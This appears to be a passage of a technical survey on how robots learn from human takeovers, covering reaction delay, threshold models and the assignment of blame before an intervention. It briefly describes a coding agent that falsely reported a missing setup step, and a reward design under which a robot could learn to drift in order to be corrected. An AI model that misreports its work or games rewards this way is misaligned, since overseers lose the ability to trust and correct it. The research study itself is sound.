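*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how long 27 people waited before intervening as they supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recording of each run up to the moment they stepped in, so differences in timing came from the people. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

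Jiang and colleagues then simulated what would have happened after each intervention. Overall, the robot explored more ground after help from experienced or intermediate users than alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake there until near the end, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored over a new one, and only a few participants noticed.

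The group of experienced users had only five members. The design also favoured waiting, because each person could intervene only once per run, and stepping in early meant giving up the chance to fix a later problem. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) analyses this situation for an AI assistant that may override a human chess player once. If the assistant knew the whole game in advance, it should use its override where it would gain the most value. During a real game it doesn't know what will happen later, so it faces an optimal stopping problem. Suppose an override now would gain 2 points, while an override on the next move has a 40% chance of gaining 7 points and a 60% chance of gaining nothing. Waiting is worth 2.8 points on average, so the assistant should wait.

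The tunnel study suggests that familiarity with a robot's ability to recover makes people patient. Yet in the study of competent and incompetent arms, Wang and colleagues found that people corrected the competent one sooner. When the arm moved directly to its target, they corrected the competent arm after about 13.5 seconds, compared with 14.3 for the incompetent one. The two results are compatible if people distinguish a robot that seldom fails from one that often recovers. The arm followed a fixed plan, so it would not have corrected a motion towards the wrong hole, however good its record.

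An overseer can also let an agent continue but watch it more closely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing from code it had inspected, when the step was there. After the first error, an overseer could have taken control, let the agent continue, or let it continue and checked its next claims more carefully. The last two options produce the same takeover log, but an overseer who checks the claims is much more likely to catch the next error than one who ignores the first.

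### Thresholds on other quantities

These models all keep a threshold. They differ from the earlier ones in what the overseer compares with it.

| Model | What the overseer or model judges | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | Value of the current action | B |
| MILE | Expected gain from acting instead of the robot | Cost of taking over, *c* |
| Progress rule | Change in value over the last *k* steps | δ |
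| Stopping rule | Value of waiting, with the option to take over later | Value of taking over now |
| Correction timing | Probability of a correction by now, given seven features of the motion | 0.5 |

MILE is less strictly Markovian than its formula suggests. Korkmaz and Bıyık gave its networks the three previous states as well as the current one, so the networks could have detected a very short stall, but nothing as long as the nine steps of the progress rule. MILE's mental model could also account for history, because someone who has watched a robot fail to grasp an object three times will expect a fourth failure. Korkmaz and Bıyık propose updating beliefs about the robot in this way as future work.

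Neither study tested the other's rule, so MILE's success in predicting ten people's takeovers is no evidence against the progress rule. The two studies' figures aren't comparable either, because a model that never predicted a takeover would have been right 60–70% of the time in MILE's study and about 92% of the time in Teegavarapu and colleagues' data. The action-value rule that the progress rule outperformed lacked MILE's mental model and cost of taking over, so MILE might have done better.

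A direct comparison would bring a robot to the same state once after steady progress and once after a stall, and show half of the overseers a preview of its next movements. If the stall made people take over more often only when they had no preview, it would be changing what they expected the robot to do, and MILE with an updated mental model could account for that. If the stall still had an effect with the preview, people would be reacting to the lack of progress itself, or to doubts about what the robot would do after the preview ended.

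## Reaction delay: when the judgment was made

An overseer may take over late because they deliberately waited to see whether the robot would recover, or because they were slow to notice the problem or reach the controls. In both cases, the logged takeover comes some time after the judgment behind it.

Suppose a robot chooses ten actions a second in the wide stretch of the corridor, and the overseer's threshold is B = 5. The robot drives straight, an action with value 8, through step 41. At step 42 it starts to drift, the value falls to 3, and the overseer objects at once. Their hand reaches the joystick 0.8 seconds later, at step 50, just as the robot begins to steer back to the centre, an action with value 10.

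Under the rule Q(s,a) < B, this log contains eight approvals of drifting and one objection to steering to the centre. More data won't average these errors out, because each late takeover biases the data in the same direction, making the mistake look better and the recovery look worse.

In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), an agent in a simulated maze learned better when simulated human feedback supplemented the maze's own reward. This advantage disappeared when the feedback arrived late and the agent did not correct for the delay.

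### Shifts and windows

The simplest correction moves every label back by a fixed amount. One algorithm in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), for example, moves each piece of feedback back two steps. In the corridor, a shift of eight steps would correctly put the objection on step 42. But if the overseer reacts in 0.4 seconds the next time, the same shift puts the objection four steps before the trouble started. The shift also has to be set in seconds, since 0.8 seconds is eight steps for this robot and about three for one that acts four times a second.

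A pre-takeover window avoids having to pick a single step. The 15-step window that Spencer and colleagues used would label steps 35 to 49 bad, which covers the whole drift but also includes seven steps of acceptable driving. A five-step window would exclude those seven steps but miss the first three steps of the drift. Schwager and colleagues describe EIL as also extending the bad stretch into the correction, until shortly before the overseer hands back control, because a late rescue passes through undesirable states too.

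Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps when they tested EIL with human experts who took over late. EIL did poorly when they labelled all 30 steps bad, and also when they labelled everything outside the bad window good. They settled on labelling a step good only if it was more than 30 steps from a takeover, which left doubtful steps unlabelled. EIL still did badly on the highway.

### A distribution over delays

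*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which spreads each label over recent steps according to how likely each reaction delay is. TAMER was designed for ratings rather than takeovers. A person watches the agent and rates its behaviour as good or bad, and the agent learns to predict these ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating.

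Let f be the probability density of the delay. If a step lasted from time t_s to t_e and the rating came at t_f, the step's share of the credit is

$$w=\int_{t_f-t_e}^{t_f-t_s} f(u)\,du$$

This is the probability that the delay was of the right length for the rating to refer to that step. Knox and Stone suggested a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and has a long tail. Its most likely delay is 0.28 seconds and its average is 0.56 seconds. Applied to the takeover in the corridor, it divides the credit like this:

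| Steps | Robot's action | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 41 | Hold straight | 22% |
| 42 to 49 | Drift to the wall | 78% |
| 50 | Steer to the centre | 0% |

The drift now gets most of the blame, but the most suspect step is 47 rather than 42 because the overseer reacted more slowly than average.

In TAMER, an unrated step provides no data, but the threshold rule treats an uninterrupted step as approval. A designer who borrows TAMER's weights therefore also has to weaken the approvals just before a takeover. Under the gamma distribution, the chance that the overseer had already objected is 29% by the end of step 42, 58% by the end of step 45 and 95% by the end of step 48. Reducing each approval's weight by the percentage for its step would be a reasonable start.

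There is little basis for using a gamma distribution. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks inspired TAMER's treatment of delay. People in those tasks know what to look for and answer as soon as they find it, while an overseer may first have to decide whether anything is wrong. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used the same distribution for spoken feedback 15 years after TAMER. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the choice of distribution as largely unexplored.

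### When the assumed delay is wrong

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of a wrong delay distribution. People trained an agent to play a bowling video game by rating it for 15 minutes. The software used a uniform distribution of delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds for nine trainers and the gamma distribution for eight others. The agents trained with the uniform distribution played better.

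The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their ratings came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution assigns only 0.6% of the credit to delays in that range, while the uniform distribution assigns 54%. With the gamma distribution, the agent was in effect learning from steps when the ball was already rolling.

The comparison involved two small groups and one game, but it shows a problem that better reaction-time data wouldn't solve. The trainers were waiting for the outcome, not reacting slowly, and the length of that wait depends on the task. The uniform distribution is safer when the designer doesn't know the delay, but it is imprecise. At the game's 20 steps a second, it spreads each rating over about 74 steps, most of which had nothing to do with the score.

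### Building the delay into the learning problem

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, write the delay into the takeover rule. Their overseer takes control at step *t* when

$$Q(s_{t-k^*},a_{t-k^*})<B$$

The overseer in this model reacts to what the car did k* steps ago, where k* is the unknown reaction delay. The value is minus the overseer's perceived probability of a catastrophe. Bi and colleagues use two techniques meant to make the result depend less on k*, which they don't estimate.

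*Backtracking* replaces the actions recorded just before a takeover with a gradual transition from an earlier good action to the overseer's first correction. The car keeps its last M steps in memory, and the designer chooses M so that the action M steps before a takeover was still a good one. Suppose the robot in the corridor was steering straight ahead at step 41 and the overseer steers 9 degrees left at step 50. With M = 9 and even spacing, the new data contain a left turn of 1 degree at step 42, 2 degrees at step 43 and so on. The robot then learns to start correcting gently as soon as it drifts. However, these replacement actions are invented, and their quality depends on the designer's guess about M.

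The other technique splits the policy into two levels. The upper level takes the camera image and a command such as "turn left", and predicts a *sub-goal*, a compact description of where the car should be k steps later. The lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. Training treats the situation the car actually reached k steps later as the correct sub-goal. It moves the upper level's prediction closer to that situation and further from a randomly chosen one, so that the upper level can't predict the same sub-goal every time.

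The idea is that a late takeover changes the car's path but not where the path ends up. If the overseer reacts a second late, the car swings wide but soon returns to its lane, roughly where a prompt takeover would have put it. This favours a large k, but distant sub-goals are harder for the lower level to reach, which favours a small one.

Bi and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, in a town with 80 other vehicles. A human took over from an automatic controller when a crash or a lane departure looked likely. Each policy started from 30 minutes of recorded driving, then drove for 15 minutes per round and was retrained between rounds. They compared ordinary and two-level policies, each trained with backtracking, on the overseer's corrections alone, or on all the driving. Backtracking and sub-goals each increased how long and how far the car drove without a takeover, and combining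 them worked best and needed the least new data. Of the five horizons they tried, from 0.25 to 3.75 seconds, 1.25 seconds worked best. At 0.25 seconds, the two-level policy did about as well as an ordinary one.

They also put backtracking, without the sub-goals, on a one-tenth-scale truck that drove among pedestrians. The number of takeovers fell over successive rounds.

These results support the techniques more than the explanation. Bi and colleagues never varied the overseer's delay, and planning a second ahead could help a car even if its overseer reacted instantly. A more direct test would have added half a second to every takeover and measured how much each method's performance fell.

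### Asking the overseer how late they were

Zhu and colleagues get information about the delay from the overseer. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that each step has an error e(s,a), which is zero for an ideal action and grows as the action gets worse. The overseer takes over when the errors of the recent steps add up to more than a threshold α:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} e(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

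If each step of the drift has an error of 1, an overseer with α = 2 takes control after three steps, at step 45, and one with α = 7 takes control after eight steps, at step 50. A single error of 10 makes both take control immediately. Errors older than *w* steps drop out of the sum, so the model is an accumulator with limited memory.

People can't report α as an exact number, but Zhu and colleagues expect them to know in hindsight roughly how late they were. After each takeover, the expert picked one of four levels:

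| Level | Situation when the expert took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps, or a missed opportunity |
| 3 | A critical state that would end the run without immediate action |
| 4 | Too late: the car had crashed, or the expert could not prevent it |

The experts also had a target level, which started low and rose as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. They treated it only as guidance, and many takeovers came late even though the experts did not try to delay them. The experts could also answer after all the driving was over. Zhu and colleagues added unsupervised runs and automatically assigned level 4 to those that ended in failure.

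The levels allow LfDI to rank stretches of driving by total error. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 must contain more error than an uninterrupted stretch at level 2, because the first stretch's total passed the higher threshold and the second's stayed below the lower one. LfDI can't rank a takeover at level 1 against an uninterrupted stretch at level 3 this way, because the laxer overseer at level 3 may have tolerated more error.

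A neural network then learns an error estimate ê for single steps from these rankings. With Ê for its sum over a stretch, the probability that stretch *i* is worse than stretch *j* is

$$P(i\text{ worse than }j)=\frac{e^{\hat E_i}}{e^{\hat E_i}+e^{\hat E_j}}$$

If the sums are 4 and 2, the probability is 0.88. The training loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 if the ranking agrees and −ln 0.12 = 2.1 if it doesn't, so training adjusts the network's estimates to match the rankings.

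The rankings alone don't constrain the estimates enough, so LfDI adds a second loss. This loss trains the network to output the size of random noise added to the overseer's own actions, treating that size as the error. This gives the estimates a scale, but ties them to the difference between two actions, regardless of the stakes. Finally, LfDI trains the policy to copy the overseer where the overseer drove, and to keep the estimated error low everywhere.

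### How well it works

In the three driving tasks, human experts supervised a simulated car. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. EIL and two other comparison methods also learn an error function. One of the two combines the noise loss with the experts' direct comparisons of pairs of stretches, and the other uses the noise loss alone.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failed |
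|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| Direct comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Noise loss alone | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

LfDI's advantage is very large on the highway, moderate at the roundabout and small at the intersection. Zhu and colleagues point out that other simulated cars often crash and block the intersection, which limits how many runs any method can complete. They also collected the most takeovers on the highway, more than 2,200. A method that learns from late takeovers should gain most where it has many to learn from.

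They then changed parts of the method on the highway:

| Version of LfDI | Distance | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 928 | 34% |
| Average of several error networks | 970 | 28% |
| Without the unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
| Target levels instead of the experts' reports | 706 | 58% |
| Without the noise loss | 381 | 99% |

The experts' reports helped, since replacing them with the target levels raised the failure rate from 34% to 58%. The rankings alone almost always failed, and the noise loss alone failed in 84% of runs, so the result depends on combining the two. Part of LfDI's lead in the main comparison came from the unsupervised runs, but even without those runs it did much better than the other methods.

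The last task used a simulated humanoid, with a program as the overseer and only 150 takeovers. LfDI earned an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for direct comparisons and 3,344 for HG-DAgger. The spread across runs was about 300, so the lead over direct comparisons is weak evidence that LfDI is better. A more informative test trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of correction data from overseers with different levels of α. The reward was 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 when they came with an average delay and 3,343 when they came late. Late corrections were worse training data even for HG-DAgger, which ignores the steps before a takeover.

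### A fixed delay

The humanoid's overseer took over late because it tolerated more error, whereas Pronovost and colleagues simulated an overseer that reacted slowly. Their overseer pressed the emergency stop a fixed number of steps after its criterion was met, or on the last step if the run ended first. They trained agents with RLIF, which trains them only to avoid takeovers, and with their own method, RIFT, which also keeps each agent close to its initial policy.

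| Delay in steps | RLIF: success rate | RIFT: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 12 | 44% | 99% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results for delays of 4 to 20 steps have margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more, so their order is not meaningful. Its performance clearly collapses at 32 steps. The delays did not affect RIFT, even though it doesn't determine when the overseer objected. RIFT tolerates imprecise takeover timing because its starting policy already contains much of the information about the task.

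The test was also easy in two ways. Every run that met the criterion still ended in a stop, so the agent could always tell which runs had gone wrong, though not at which step. The delay was constant, which is the only case a fixed shift would correct perfectly. A person whose delay varied between takeovers would be a harder test for both methods.

### Slow or tolerant?

In LfDI, α is formally the amount of error the overseer tolerates, but Zhu and colleagues also use it for attention, describing an attentive expert as having a low α and a distracted one as having a high α. In the corridor, an overseer who objects at step 42 and needs 0.8 seconds to act takes over at step 50, as does one who reacts instantly and has α = 7.

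Confusing a slow overseer with a tolerant one is often harmless for training. The ranking depends on how bad things had become by the time of the takeover, and the four levels describe that whatever the reason for the delay. The confusion does harm when an overseer looks away while the robot makes a serious error and recovers, because the ranking then treats that stretch as mild. It also matters to anyone who wants to know what the overseer values, since a slow overseer wants the robot to stop drifting immediately, while a tolerant one doesn't mind a short drift.

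Comparing gradual with sudden failures could distinguish a slow overseer from a tolerant or accumulating one. The table gives the value of the robot's behaviour at the moment each overseer takes over, assuming that value falls at a steady rate. The slow overseer has B = 5 and a delay of 0.8 seconds. The tolerant one has B = 3 and no delay. The accumulating one also reacts instantly, but adds up the shortfall below 5 over time and takes over when the total reaches 0.8.

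| Fall in value per second | Slow | Tolerant | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

If every failure in the log developed at 2.5 points per second, the three overseers would be indistinguishable. Gradual failures reveal the slow overseer's threshold almost exactly, because the value changes little during the delay, and sudden failures reveal the delay itself. The log must include failures of at least three speeds, because with only two, some combination of threshold and delay would fit the accumulating overseer just as well.

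A designer can't observe these values directly, and distance from the wall is a poor substitute, because a fast drift is more dangerous than a slow one at the same distance. Slowing a simulator's clock is a cleaner method, since the same failure then unfolds more slowly. Delays measured in emergencies may be too short for calmer situations, because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time.

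Brief mistakes also help distinguish a slow overseer from a tolerant one. If a robot drifts for half a second and then corrects itself, a tolerant overseer does nothing, but a slow one may grab the joystick after the robot has recovered. Takeovers that regularly happen while the robot is acting well therefore suggest a delay.

An experimenter might also be able to time the judgment separately from the hand movement. Poole and Lee describe an electrical brain response to observed errors, with a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. If the response immediately followed the start of the drift but the takeover came a second later, the overseer had noticed the drift and was either waiting or tolerating it. A late response would mean they had not noticed it sooner. Single readings are noisy, so the experimenter would have to repeat the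 same failure many times. A simpler option is to replay the run and ask the overseer to mark when they first saw something wrong and when they first wanted to step in.

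## Assigning blame to the actions before a takeover

Even if the overseer can say exactly when they first objected, the mistake may have come earlier. Suppose the robot in the corridor speeds up at step 10 and is then going too fast for the narrow stretch ahead. From step 11 on, it brakes and steers as well as it can, but the overseer still has to take over at step 50. Of the 40 actions from step 10 until the takeover, only the first was to blame.

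On another run, the robot starts to drift at step 20, when it is 80 cm from the wall, and gets 2 cm closer with every step. The overseer takes over at step 50, with 20 cm left. No single step did much harm, since holding straight for any one of the thirty would have delayed the takeover by only one step. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people tended to take over after progress had been flat or falling for a while, so gradual failures like this one may be common.

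A training method must specify how much blame to assign to each of the robot's steps before a takeover. A fatal action and a slow drift make this difficult in different ways.

### Windows of fixed length

The 15-step window that Spencer and colleagues used would cover steps 35 to 49 in both runs. In the first run, the fatal action falls outside the window, so EIL labels it good enough and labels 15 steps of sensible braking as bad. The robot may then choose something worse than braking the next time it is going too fast. In the second run, the window covers only the last half of the drift, so EIL labels the first half good enough. The window can also be too long, as it was when the drift began at step 42.

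Spencer and colleagues say that EIL's performance degrades smoothly towards HG-DAgger's when the window is poorly chosen. In the highway tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, EIL did worse than HG-DAgger.

*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses a fixed window, labelling the last K actions before each takeover undesirable. It uses these labels to refine a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions.

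### Leaving doubtful steps out

A designer who doubts the quality of the steps before a takeover can leave them out of training. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also chose a 15-step window, because their operator took about two seconds to react and the robot performed about 15 actions in that time. Their system, Sirius, trains the robot by imitation and gives the steps in that window zero weight, so the robot learns neither to copy them nor to avoid them.

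Sirius sorts the data into four classes and weights each step in class *c* by

$$w_c=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) the share the designer wants it to have. Corrections get half of the total, demonstrations keep their true share, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. With made-up shares for the data, the weights come out like this:

| Class | Share of the data | Target share | Weight |
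|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's last 15 steps before a takeover | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 65% | 40% | 0.62 |

In the run with the fatal action, Sirius loses 15 steps of sensible braking, which does little harm in a large dataset. But the fatal action counts as an ordinary robot step, so the robot learns to copy it with a weight of 0.62. The same happens with the first half of the drift.

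When Liu and colleagues treated the steps in the window as ordinary robot data, the success rate fell in both simulated tasks. This supports leaving those steps out, though it doesn't show that 15 was the right number of steps. The evidence is also limited because only one operator supervised each task.

IQL, a value-learning method, did much worse than Sirius when trained on Sirius's data with a reward of −0.25 for each step in the window before a takeover, +0.25 for each step under human control and +1 for success. The reward for human control may have contributed to this result, so it isn't clear evidence against penalizing the steps before a takeover. With a discount rate of 0.99, 15 penalized steps followed by a 30-step rescue are worth about +2.1, not counting the reward for success, while 45 steps without a takeover are worth 0. A mistake could therefore be assigned a higher value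 than uneventful operation because of the rescue that followed.

### Letting value learning carry the penalty back

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues give the robot a reward of −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. Value learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions, because each action's value includes the discounted value of what follows, so RLIF doesn't need a window of actions to blame. If an action leads to a takeover with probability *p*, and the penalty comes *k* steps later, the penalty contributes −pγᵏ to the action's value, where γ is the discount factor.

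| Steps before the penalty | Certain takeover, γ = 0.95 | Even chance, γ = 0.95 | Certain takeover, γ = 0.99 | Even chance, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| 39 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.34 |

Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. Their robot's episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so even the first action could receive more than half of a penalty given at the end.

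The robot chooses between actions in the same state, so blame depends on how an action's value compares with those of the alternatives, not on whether that value is low. In the run with the fatal action, every option at step 30 leads to a takeover, so they all end up with roughly the same low value. At step 10, speeding up is worth −0.68, while keeping the same speed is worth 0 if it avoids a takeover. Value learning can therefore find the fatal action, but only if it also has runs in which the robot kept its speed at step 10 and avoided a takeover.

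The slow drift gives RLIF a weaker signal. If the robot will keep drifting anyway, holding straight for one step only delays the penalty. With γ = 0.99, doing so ten steps before the penalty raises the value from −0.904 to −0.895, a difference that estimation errors could easily hide. The overseer's corrections help by showing the learner that turning back to the centre ends the danger. But once the robot has learned to turn back just in time, the earlier part of the drift no longer leads to a penalty, so RLIF does not discourage it.

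Luo and colleagues demonstrated the backward spread on a 6-by-6 grid, where the agent had to follow a specific route. After 20 rounds of five runs each, the learned values were high along the route and low elsewhere. These values differed from the true ones, but the agent still chose the best action at every step from start to goal. This was an easy test, since the grid was small enough to calculate the true values exactly.

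### Withholding the credit for a rescue

Many systems also reward the robot for completing the task, which can cause the opposite error. If a person rescues a failing run and the task then succeeds, the system may reward the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, do not label those mistakes with the run's outcome. In a run with takeovers, they label only the robot's own steps after the last takeover as "success" or "failure", and they use the corrections as examples to imitate. In both corridor runs, everything before step 50 would therefore receive neither credit nor blame.

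The evidence for which actions to blame has to come from other runs. In each training round, the robot made 100 attempts, and a person rescued only about half of those that were failing. The rest failed, and every step in those runs was labelled a failure. From the labelled steps, a network learns to estimate the probability *p* that the robot will succeed from each state. Fang and colleagues then score each step by how much it changes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If speeding up cut *p* from 0.9 to 0.2 in one step, that step would score −3.6. If *p* fell by the same amount during a steady 30-step drift, each step would score about −0.12.

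This is a sensible way to divide the blame in both cases, but the method uses the scores only to weight the actions it imitates. It gives failed runs a weight of zero, so it doesn't train the robot to avoid what went wrong in them. Also, letting half of the failures happen is acceptable for a robot that packs snacks but not for a car in traffic.

On three two-armed tasks with soft objects, such as zipping up a pencil pouch, the best trained versions succeeded in 92%, 88% and 38% of attempts, up from 36%, 44% and 12%. No experiment changed only the rule of withholding the outcome, so its contribution to these gains is unknown. The method also needs an accurate record of who was in control at each step.

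A less drastic approach is to keep the reward for success but reduce it over the suspect steps, as the PACT method does in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates progress from 0 to 1. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT treats the steps from that drop until progress recovers, or until the takeover, as suspect.

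PACT bases the size of the reduction on the estimated values of the robot's and human's actions at the moment of the takeover. If the current estimates are 0.7 for the robot's action and 0.5 for the human's, they are inconsistent with the human's choice by 0.2. PACT subtracts that amount from the learning target of the last suspect step and progressively less from earlier ones, down to 0.01 (5% of the full amount) at the first. Liu and colleagues reason that the evidence against the early steps is weaker.

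In five tasks on a real arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL, which adds corrections to the data for ordinary value learning. After 30 minutes of training on a block-insertion task, the robot succeeded 90% of the time with the reduction and 60% without it, so even an approximate guess at the bad stretch seems to help. However, PACT would probably overlook both corridor mistakes, because speeding up looks like progress and a robot that drifts by 2 cm a step is still getting closer to the end of the corridor.

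The reduction may also correct inaccurate value estimates rather than a flaw in value learning itself. HIL-SERL computes each target from the action the robot would take next, not the one the human took. With accurate estimates, a mistake would get credit for the later success only to the extent that the robot could now recover from it without help. With little data, the network may fail to distinguish the robot's likely action from the human's better one, and so give the mistake too much credit.

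### Rewarding a correction but not the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, a method that gives the robot a bonus, *b*, for steps that the human controls. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the human did without requiring it to copy poor corrections exactly.

Ordinary value learning would also credit the bonus to the actions before the takeover. If b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a 20-step correction earns about 1.8 in discounted bonuses. A drift ten steps before the correction would be credited with about 1.65, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The robot would learn to drift so that the overseer would correct it.

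To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two *critics*, networks that estimate action values. Their targets are

$$y_{\text{task}}=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$y_{\text{opt}}=r+b\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{human in control}\}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the task reward, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action the robot's policy would choose there. The policy maximizes the second, *optimistic* critic, with a small extra term for imitating the corrections. Both critics take their estimate of future value from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The bonus for a correction therefore doesn't raise the value of the step before it. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps have a bonus, and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic.

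Teegavarapu and colleagues compared using one critic with using two on a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread over all the visited squares and the agent got stuck, but with two critics the agent reached the goal. In simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

They also refined a pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The baseline, BC+RL, combines value learning with imitation of the corrections but has no bonus.

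| Task and method | Completed the full task | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack pocket, BC+RL | 0% | 25.2% |
| Bottle into a backpack pocket, Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans, BC+RL | 30% | 23.8% |
| Pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 attempts per method and is hard to attribute to luck in the attempts themselves. The difference in the coffee result, seven successes against three, could be chance because each method had only ten attempts.

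Q-OIL avoids rewarding the steps before a takeover but doesn't penalize them, so in both corridor runs the robot would have to discover from the task reward alone that speeding up or drifting was a mistake. RLIF does penalize those steps, yet with real people it failed to learn within the time allowed, while Q-OIL succeeded. With few runs, the robot may learn more from a correction, which gives it an alternative to try, than from a takeover penalty, which indicates only that something went wrong.

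### Copying a correction forward

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, look ahead from the takeover instead of back. Their interface shows the overseer where the robot will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps taking its current action. This lets the overseer take over before the mistake does any damage.

Suppose the overseer of the drifting robot takes over when the robot is 60 cm from the wall and steers 5 degrees left. The robot was forecast to be at 58, 56, 54 and 52 cm over the next four steps. For the current state and each of the four forecast states, the method records that steering left is better than drifting. It then trains the policy to make the better action more likely than the worse one and to imitate the corrections, so the robot learns what to do closer to the wall without having to go there.

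This assumes that the same correction would still be right a few steps later, which becomes less plausible the further ahead the method looks. Cai and colleagues bound the gap between the human's expected return, J(π_h), and the robot's, J(π_n), by

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the training data differ from those the robot visits. As the number of imagined states, L, grows, δ_dist shrinks but δ_pref, the error in the copied corrections, grows. The term ε is the training error. In a driving simulator, success was highest at L = 4.

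With a real person supervising, the trained car succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, of which the person had controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 steps under human control, and EIL reached 1%. In tests with a program as the overseer, Cai and colleagues found that the comparisons mattered more than the copied corrections. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives, but in only 36% when it imitated the corrections in the imagined states without recording which action to avoid.

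Looking ahead suits a slow drift, because a drifting robot does keep repeating its action. It doesn't help with the fatal action, because a one-second forecast made at step 10 ends at step 20, before anything looks wrong.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* compares actions only in situations that actually occurred, so its method doesn't have to guess at future states. While the human is in control, the software repeatedly queries the robot's policy for the action it would take, and records the human's action as better than that prediction. If the operator hands back control after seeing a prediction, the software treats that prediction as accepted and doesn't count it as a bad example. The comparisons exclude the robot's steps before the takeover, so the method doesn't assign blame to the fatal action or the early drift.

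### Would another choice have avoided the takeover?

The *counterfactual standard* blames an action if a different choice would have avoided the takeover. For the robot's action *a* and an alternative *a′*, the blame is

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)-P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a')$$

where the robot follows its usual policy afterwards. This gives the right answer for the fatal action. If keeping its speed at step 10 would have avoided the takeover, speeding up gets a blame of 1, and the braking gets 0 because nothing the robot could do by then would have helped. With no discounting, and runs that end at the first takeover, this blame equals the difference between RLIF's values for the two actions. RLIF can estimate it by comparing runs that happened to differ, while a replay tests it directly.

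*ProAS* (2026) includes such a replay for a language-model agent that had failed a household task in a text-based game. The run had no overseer, so the researchers tested what would have avoided the failure. For each of four actions, they restored the run to just before that action, forbade it and generated 50 new continuations.

| Unproductive steps from this action onwards | New runs that succeeded |
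|---|---|
| 47 | 24% |
| 23 | 16% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 4 | 0% |

Changing the earliest action helped most, whereas PACT assigns most of the blame to the latest one. But this result comes from a single failed run, and an agent that restarts earlier also has more time to recover by luck. Generating 50 continuations without forbidding any action would show how much of the improvement came from restarting alone.

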